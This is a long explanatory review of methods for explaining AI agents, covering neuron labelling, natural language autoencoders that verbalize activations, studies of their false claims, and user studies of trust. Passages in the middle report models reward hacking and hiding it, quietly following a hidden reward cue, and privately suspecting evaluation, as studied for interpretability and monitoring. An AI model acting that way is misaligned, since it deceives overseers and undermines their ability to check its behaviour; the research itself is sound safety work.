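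An outsider's explanation was almost as useful, probably because language models learn from similar text and give similar weight to things like age or income. This result may not carry over to explaining a chess network or a Crafter agent, which a language model doesn't resemble in this way. In Crafter, the language model that relied on general knowledge did worst.

Other studies disagree about whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain those same computations, including more capable ones. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models explain both their own and each other's behaviour. It found no consistent advantage for self-explanation, and the explainer's general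 ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than that of other models.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

The main objection to counterfactual simulation is that a reader can predict an agent correctly even if the explanation gives the wrong reasons. This can happen when the reader ignores the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how programs would classify texts, such as film reviews or short biographies. The program had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct classification would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors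 scored above 0.7 when they knew only the names of the categories. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the program's mistakes without any information about the program, presumably because the same texts are difficult for both. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

Measuring the gain over a baseline partly answers this objection, because an explanation then gets no credit for what a reader could guess without it. Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the agent's errors in the test. Hase and Potts (2026) go further in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They keep only the counterfactuals on which the predictor and the model disagree about the right answer, so a predictor that just solves the problem itself will fail.

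The size of the gain still depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Human participants, who worked on a smaller set of questions, gained only 2 points. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that the same text would help a person.

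The objection is harder to answer when the reader does use the explanation and its false reason gives the right prediction. If a maze's exit is in the corner, "it goes to the exit" can correctly predict the moves of an agent that is really heading for the corner. The best reply is to choose situations in which the rival explanations imply different actions, such as a maze with the exit somewhere else. In Crafter, Kim, Mun and colleagues show two agents that choose the same action in the same situation by different rules, so no explanation of that action can be tested properly without changing the situation. More varied changes will rule out more false reasons. But someone has to think of the rival explanation first, and the tests in FAX come from the same language model that wrote the draft, so a rival explanation missing from the draft may also go untested.

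Even a perfect score would establish only behavioural faithfulness, leaving open whether the stated reasons are causes in the agent's computation. The schoolbook account of addition predicts Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to every sum the model gets right, though the model doesn't add that way. *ALMANACS* accordingly treats success at prediction as a necessary condition for an explanation to be faithful and complete, so a failure shows that something in the explanation is false or missing.

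A good score is even weaker evidence if developers have trained the explainer to achieve it. Hase and Potts rewarded language models for written reasoning that helped another model predict their answers. In some tests, they added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. Training made a monitor better at telling from the reasoning whether the cue had changed the answer, raising its score by 35 points. For more general changes to the questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The monitor's improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one.

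## Explaining an AI from its internal activity

An explanation can correctly predict an agent's answers even if it is wrong about how the agent computes them, so some researchers build explainers that examine the agent's internal activity. Probes in chess and Go engines mostly test for concepts chosen beforehand. A language model can describe in ordinary words what another network's internal activity seems to represent, without a preset list of concepts.

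### Labels for single neurons

In 2023 OpenAI tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by labelling its neurons. A neuron computes one of the numbers in a layer. That number may be high when the model reads certain words and close to zero otherwise, and the label is supposed to say which words those are. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 both write the labels and test them. The software news site InfoQ (2023) describes how the test works. The whole procedure has three steps:

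1. **Explain.** GPT-4 looks at texts that activate the neuron strongly and writes a short label for what they have in common.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the label and a text, and guesses how active the neuron is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** A program compares the guesses with the neuron's real activity.

Suppose the label is "words of apology" and the text is "We are sorry to say no":

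| | We | are | sorry | to | say | no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Correlation, one of several formulas for the comparison, gives this label a score of 0.94. But the neuron also responds a little to "no" and may actually respond to bad news of any kind.

Most of the real labels scored much lower. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. People wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels, but the labelling method worked poorly on larger models.

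An explanation can get a perfect score without showing what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" predicts the neuron's activity perfectly in both cases.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels in two stricter ways. The first test checks whether a neuron is active on every text that mentions the concept and on no others. The second checks whether interfering with the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and interfering with those neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

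Researchers have since applied the same procedure to features, which are directions in a layer's activations, like those that Lin and colleagues found in Leela. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many directions and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. The autoencoder doesn't name the directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how a person or a language model names each one after looking at the texts where it is most active, and how the name's score still depends on how well it predicts the direction's activity in other text. A name for something that merely tends to accompany the real trigger can therefore score well until it is tested on texts where the two don't appear together.

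### From an activation to a paragraph

A neuron or a feature is one small part of a model. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that describes a whole list of activations at once. (Researchers often call the whole list "an activation", in the singular.) Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together, both made from copies of the agent:

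1. The agent reads a text. A program records its activation, h, at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the agent's layers up to the one where h came from. It reads the description, without seeing h, and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
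4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The verbalizer's reward is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

which means subtracting the two lists number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and putting a minus sign in front. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the reward is −(0.04 + 0.04) = −0.08. A perfect reconstruction earns 0, the highest possible reward.

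To judge a verbalizer over many activations, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

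The reward does not require readable English. An unmodified copy of the agent wrote nonsense when it received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised a text up to a given token, the verbalizer learned to produce that summary from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE went up. The fluent style therefore comes from Claude's summaries and is not evidence that a description is accurate.

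The two networks could also have developed a private code that hid the information in word order or odd phrasing. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The recipe works only if the agent is a language model. Leela wasn't trained to generate text, so a copy of it can't serve as a verbalizer. QUEEN reads Leela's activations, but no step of its training checks whether the text it generates describes them.

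### Rabbits and Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had started the second line. To test whether the description reflected a plan, the researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's real activation. When this change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the result is good evidence that the description had captured a plan that affects what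 the model writes.

In a second case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, then found examples where somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

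Verbalizers also helped in a more realistic test. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the program that scores models' answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing this. Another language model investigating it with a verbalizer could find the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. A verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring program, but one for a later layer mentioned individual habits without connecting them to that program.

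On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on questions about properties of the text rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tests. The scores are therefore useful for comparing verbalizers, but they don't show that a verbalizer reveals anything you couldn't learn by reading the text.

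The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentions. Such errors usually relate to the text's subject. Statements about the general theme are more often true than those about names or quotations, and a statement is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and use other methods to check anything important. A non-expert who sees only one description cannot tell which parts recur.

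### Better reconstruction, more unsupported claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the descriptions are wrong, using four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text the agent had read. In a separate test, the same model used only the description to answer multiple-choice questions about such things as the text's topic, its tense or whether it mentioned a certain name.

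| Agent | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be informative even when most of it is false. In one of the texts, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description correctly indicated that the sentence gives someone's real name, but it supplied the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could correctly answer that the text is about a person's name but would misidentify the person.

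A reader might do well on such questions just by learning the topic. Lek and colleagues therefore use hard negatives, which are descriptions of very similar texts that call for a different answer. In their example, Alice lends a book to Bob in one text, and Bob lends one to Alice in the other. The two texts use the same words, but the question of who lent the book has a different answer in each. The reader answers the question about the first text twice, once with its own description and once with the description of the second text:

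separation = ln(probability of the right answer with its own description ÷ probability with the other description)

If the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 with the first description and 0.2 with the second, the separation is ln 4, or about 1.4. If both descriptions mention only that somebody lent a book, the probabilities are the same and the separation is 0.

Lek and colleagues trained new verbalizers for three models with Anthropic's recipe. Within the first few hundred training steps, the average separation rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 to between 1.2 and 2.4, so the descriptions became much more specific to each text. Unsupported claims and writing faults also increased over the whole of training. The researchers combined the two into one index, whose correlation with the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss model. Fraser-Taliente and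 colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude verbalizers, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count errors. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

The reward allows this because it compares only h and ĥ, and no part of the training checks the description against the text. An invented surname can help the reconstructor if it produces numbers close to those for the real surname, and it may help more than a vague but true phrase such as "a person's name". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found a pattern that fits this explanation. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim.

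True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose a description truthfully narrows these down to the first two. The reconstructor must answer with a single vector of length 1. If it answers (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the same answer would have errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description earns nothing even though it rules out half the possibilities. A false detail that happened to lead the reconstructor to the correct activation would earn the full reward.

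Their remedy, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it has to remove with the help of the description. In the example, if the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description now helps by ruling out (0, 1). Training repeats this at many noise levels and rewards descriptions that make the activation easier to recover.

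| Agent | Unsupported claims, Anthropic's recipe | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered, Anthropic's recipe | Questions answered, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions are just as informative and contain fewer unsupported claims, but most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA doesn't compare the description with the text either. Lek and colleagues considered adding this comparison but expect it would push the verbalizer away from what it can extract from the activation alone.

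A claim that is missing from the text may still be true of the agent's state. The first line of the couplet doesn't mention a rabbit, and the question that drew a Russian answer didn't mention that its author was Russian. Both descriptions were useful because they went beyond the text. Lek and colleagues don't count claims about upcoming text or hidden computation, since these can't be checked against the source text. Both research teams use "confabulation" for false claims about the text, but these are closer to hallucinations in the sense used here. The figures of 76% to 93% therefore don't show how often verbalizers confabulate about the agent's reasons, though they give readers little cause to accept claims about those reasons without further evidence.

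### Finding a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation, even when it succeeds. An explanation has to describe what an activation does, but rebuilding the activation only requires identifying it.

In one hypothetical example, a description lists some words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the purpose would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. But a non-expert would regard the purpose as the explanation.

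They contrast this with a test from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also traced how the model adds. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference.

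The Texas activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or by the state's nickname, "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor gets Texas from both descriptions, they receive the same score, even though only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealisation, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not lead to identical reconstructions. They also accept that the Dallas test has a weakness, since the Texas feature belongs to a simplified substitute for the model. However, the answer "Sacramento" came from the real model, which makes the test much harder to pass by accident.

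This argument seems right about what a reconstruction score can establish, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong about what a state does. In a few cases Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did intervene, as when they turned the rabbit into a mouse. In another experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference to alter the model's activations, and the model gave odd numbers more often. They conclude that the description had captured the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state affected the choice, but note that the edit could have the same effect if the state were only a record of the instructions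 or a tendency towards even numbers.

The same doubt applies to finding out whether a model suspects it is being tested, a use that Anthropic cares about more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. In ten of the evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in its own text. The signs became less frequent, or at least no more frequent, when the researchers rewrote the questions to seem more realistic. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that merely registers exam-like formatting would vary in the same way. A non-expert who is told that the model thinks it is being tested would get a very different idea of the model from one who is told that it has noticed a multiple-choice question.

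Some tools avoid this problem because their output contains no statements. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers as single tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses in its reasoning. For the Dallas question, such a tool might output only "Texas". That output can't include a made-up account of how the model used Texas, but a non-expert would have to work out why Texas matters.

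### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is also a language model, so its reports may include facts from its own training. Suppose an agent processes a sentence about a footballer, and a verbalizer reports that the agent's activation encodes "Argentina". The activation may encode the player's nationality, or it may encode only the player's name and the verbalizer may have added the nationality. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers. Reading activations instead of the text is worthwhile only if it reveals privileged information.

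Li and colleagues first examined a set of questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, the agent reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. They compared two older methods with a model that read the text and the question but saw no activations. In each row, the same model serves as agent, verbalizer and reader of the text.

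| Model | Text only | Verbalizer trained to answer questions | Untrained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text, so good results on these questions are not evidence that a verbalizer has extracted any information about the agent's computation.

A verbalizer could answer by recovering the original text from the activations and working from that. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to turn Llama's activations back into text, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer questions from the result. The copy got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the trained verbalizer, and it came close or did better on most of the other subjects. This shows that the activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer this way, though it doesn't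 prove that verbalizers do.

The more direct test used facts that the verbalizer had learned and the agent had not. The verbalizer tended to make up answers from its own knowledge. It described the agent's knowledge only when the two models had learned similar things. Such an explainer would be least reliable when the agent lacks some knowledge, and that gap may be exactly what a person needs to hear about.

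Unlike the verbalizers in these tests, Anthropic's start as copies of the agent and aren't asked a question. Because they start as copies, they should contain much the same factual knowledge as the agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the lack of a question an advantage, because a question hints at an answer. They had also trained activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions. When they asked one about a conversation on getting past electronic locks, it produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. A copy can still infer things from an activation that the agent never inferred, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizers may do this.

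Using a different model as the verbalizer is even harder. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered between 0% and 20% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, compared with 41% to 84% for a copy of Llama. For now, the most successful way to put a network's activations into words is to use a closely related network, so these methods are a poor guide to explaining a chess engine or a maze agent.

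### CHIVE

If descriptions of activations reveal why an agent acts as it does, they should help people predict what it will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this using counterfactual simulation. All four researchers had helped build at least one of the tools they tested, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

The first step was to collect many real and puzzling actions. A system called CHIVE runs a language model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another language model picks out unexpected behaviour, then investigates it by editing the prompt and running the first model again, usually with five to 15 edits per case.

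In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain computer code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs are named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it therefore gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it gives 2 to 9, and made a mistake about the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the error. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

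Each edit gives a question with a known answer: would this edit change the behaviour? Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points. The questions whose answer is no are not easy to spot, because they come from edits that the investigating model had selected as promising enough to try.

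The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. In some conditions, it could also read the agent's activations by using one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. It couldn't change anything in the agent, since it might then run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

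None of the tools improved the predictions for either agent. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The researchers also rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better instructions and settings, but neither helped.

The predictor used the tools, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the randomNum case, the natural language autoencoder described the function as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor.

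Karvonen and colleagues also found that the tools' descriptions nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour. But the predictor could usually see both in the conversation already, and needed to know how they were connected. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This is what one would expect if Šekrst and Geld are right, because training rewards a verbalizer for stating a cause only when the statement helps to rebuild the activation.

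In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues note some limits of the test. Most of the behaviour it covered was fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd turn in a story. More complicated behaviour, such as an attempt to fool a grader, may leave clearer traces in the activations. Investigators also often want to know what a model represented when it acted, which is a different question from what would have changed its action. But Karvonen and colleagues add that claims about what a model represented often imply something about what would have changed its action. For example, a report that a model saw its bypass of a security check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it seen the bypass as illegitimate. They conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive evidence until someone tests them by changing the prompt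 or the activations.

CHIVE's records were more useful for training. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. They also became better at judging whether their answer depended on a planted cue of the kind Hase and Potts used, although the training included no such cues. Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and mixed results.

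Anthropic now relies on activation readers more than it used to, despite their faults. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the company's team for studying the inside of neural networks was moving from seeking a complete account of how models work to safety research that could be useful within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what the models write. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

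## What non-experts learn from an explanation

Researchers who read an agent's activations can check a description by experiment, but a non-expert usually has only the explanation and perhaps some view of what the agent did. People often assume that if non-experts like an explanation, they can also predict the agent better and notice when something is wrong, so it helps to measure all three separately.

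| Outcome | What researchers ask people | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | How helpful or convincing is this explanation? | Ratings, or the share who choose it over another |
| Prediction | What will the agent do next? | Correct predictions with the explanation, compared with those made without it |
| Error detection | Is this statement true? Is the AI's answer right? | How much more often people accept what is right than what is wrong |

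For error detection, it isn't enough to count the errors that people catch, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. A fairer measure is

discrimination = share of right items accepted − share of wrong items accepted

Someone who accepts 90% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones scores 0.60. Accepting 90% of each kind, or rejecting every statement, gives a score of 0.

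### Reasons for a frog

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, studied only which explanations people preferred. Their program explained an agent's moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They call these explanations "rationales", meaning justifications based on how a human would think, and they say that a rationale need not reveal how the agent decided.

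The training material came from 60 people who played the game. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud. This produced more than 2,000 moves with reasons. A neural network then learned to turn the state of the game and a move into a reason, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". The training never compared the text with an agent's computation.

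In the first study, 128 people watched five short videos of moves. Each video came with three reasons: the network's, one picked at random from the players' collection, and one that the researchers considered the players' best. People rated how much each reason gave them confidence in the frog, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand why "the agent" behaved as it did. The network's reasons scored higher than the random ones on all four scales but lower than the best human ones. However, human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no artificial agent whose reasons the text could have matched. Some participants judged understandability by asking whether they would have given the same reasons themselves, which tests plausibility.

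Another 65 people compared two versions of the network. One received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, while the other received the whole board and wrote longer reasons. People preferred the longer reasons. When asked which version gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 chose the one with longer reasons and 15 chose the other. Several said that the agent with the longer reasons planned ahead and that the other only reacted. Both texts described the same moves, so the apparent difference in foresight came entirely from the explainer. One participant expected that knowing the agent's plans would help them catch its mistakes in advance. Ehsan and colleagues did not test this, and the network had no access to any plan.

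### Predicting a rescue team

Zhang and colleagues measured all three outcomes with 29 people, mostly university students, in the search-and-rescue grid where a medic and an engineer look for victims. They compared their rule-based explanations, which a language model writes from a decision tree, with a language model's text based on raw records, the tree's rules in fixed template sentences, and a human expert's explanations.

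In the prediction task, participants watched an animation of an agent whose strategy they did not know. They predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. In the preference task, they compared two explanations after watching an animation that also showed the agent's next action. In both tasks, they were also asked to mark anything false.

| Rule-based text compared with | Correct predictions | Preference |
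|---|---|---|
| No explanation | More with the rule-based text | Not tested |
| Text from raw records | More with the rule-based text | No clear preference |
| Rules in template sentences | More with the rule-based text | Rule-based text |
| Expert's text | No clear difference | Expert's text |

People liked the text from raw records about as much as the rule-based text, even though it was much less useful for predicting the agent. They liked the expert's text more, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. *Understanding Your Agent*, an earlier version of the work from 2023, reported that laypeople significantly preferred the rule-based explanations to baseline explanations. The newer results suggest that such a preference is weak evidence of understanding.

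The size of the gain over no explanation is uncertain, because the paper's main text gives an odds ratio of 4.0, while its appendix gives 14.2 and assigns the 4.0 to the comparison with template sentences. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so someone who would be right half the time without an explanation would be right 80% of the time if the odds ratio is 4.0 and 93% if it is 14.2. The appendix is probably correct, because participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one kind. The comparison with no explanation should therefore have the smallest margin of error, and the 14.2 does. The gain is statistically significant with either figure.

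Participants were instructed to predict the next move "according to the explanation", so they were supposed to follow the text even if they distrusted it. The results therefore show that the rule-based text usually pointed to the right action, but not that people would have relied on it without that instruction.

The rule-based text could also be noticeably better or worse than the expert's without this study detecting it. One text led to a correct prediction and the other did not in only 16 cases. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a 10 to 6 split of these cases, and only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant.

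### Errors that people missed or excused

Participants' marks had no reliable connection with the actual hallucinations in the text (the odds ratio was 1.6, where 1 means no connection). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. But the standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have had some ability that the study was too small to find.

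The instruction slides did warn participants that explanations might contain wrong reasoning, using the example of the medic who walks past a victim. Hallucinations had no significant effect on the accuracy of participants' predictions. This is possible because an explanation can misdescribe one room and still get the agent's direction right.

In interviews afterwards, some participants acknowledged that the explanations from raw records did not match the agent's strategy. They had still rated these explanations as highly as the rule-based ones, or higher, reasoning that they could be valid for an agent with a different strategy. They judged whether an explanation made sense for some agent, but the question was whether it was true of the agent they had watched.

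### Text or video

Zhang and colleagues' explanations cover one action at a time, whereas SySLLM describes an agent's whole strategy by having a language model summarise records of its runs. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the latest paper on the system, compares these summaries with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that looks for important and varied moments. The 192 participants, recruited online, saw agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. One agent was efficient, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one acted at random.

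In the first task, people watched an agent for two minutes and then rated both kinds of summary. Most (75.5%) preferred the text. An earlier version of the paper, by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), lists clarity, usefulness and accuracy among the qualities people rated. They could judge the text's accuracy only by comparing it with the video they had just watched.

The second task tested what people had learned. Each person received either the text or the clips for an agent and had to pick that agent out from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their choices than people who watched the clips. The task is easier than predicting what an agent will do in a new situation, because people only had to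 recognise behaviour they were shown.

One participant preferred the text because the agent seemed to turn at random in the video and "the summary explains why". But the language model had only a description of the task and a record of what the agent saw, what it did and the rewards it received, so any reason it gave was an inference. For example, in a world with two coloured doors, SySLLM wrote that the agent opens the red door before the blue one, "optimizing reward accumulation". The record shows that order, but an agent that had only learned to go to red things first could have received the same summary.

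Admoni and colleagues also had graduate students in reinforcement learning check the summaries. The students watched a two-minute video of each of eight agents and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's text covered 84% of the points they made, and they judged 84% of its points correct. This includes two agents that play Crafter, which the 82% given earlier left out. All the students rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Like SySLLM, the students saw only the agents' behaviour, so they could not check the reasons it gave.

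### Explanations and wrong answers

Over-trust means accepting what an AI system says or does when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied it in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam instead of game-playing agents. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1 were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

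Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answers. One group saw only the answers, while the other four each saw one addition, which was R1's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments, so in those two groups one AI system was explaining another's answer. The last column below shows the discrimination measure defined above.

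| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues call the reasoning and the one-sided arguments persuasive but not informative. This is too harsh, because in their own table people told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with none. With the full reasoning, people accepted more right answers and the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, and only the arguments for and against lowered it by more than a few points, from 54.2% to 46.9%. Each percentage is based on about 100 verdicts,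 so even that drop could easily be chance.

Another measure of over-trust gives a different ranking. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The figure was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with a one-sided argument and 40.9% with arguments for and against. By this measure, the one-sided argument did better than no explanation because it persuaded people to accept many more right answers and only a few more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is very harmful, the number of wrong answers accepted matters more than this figure.

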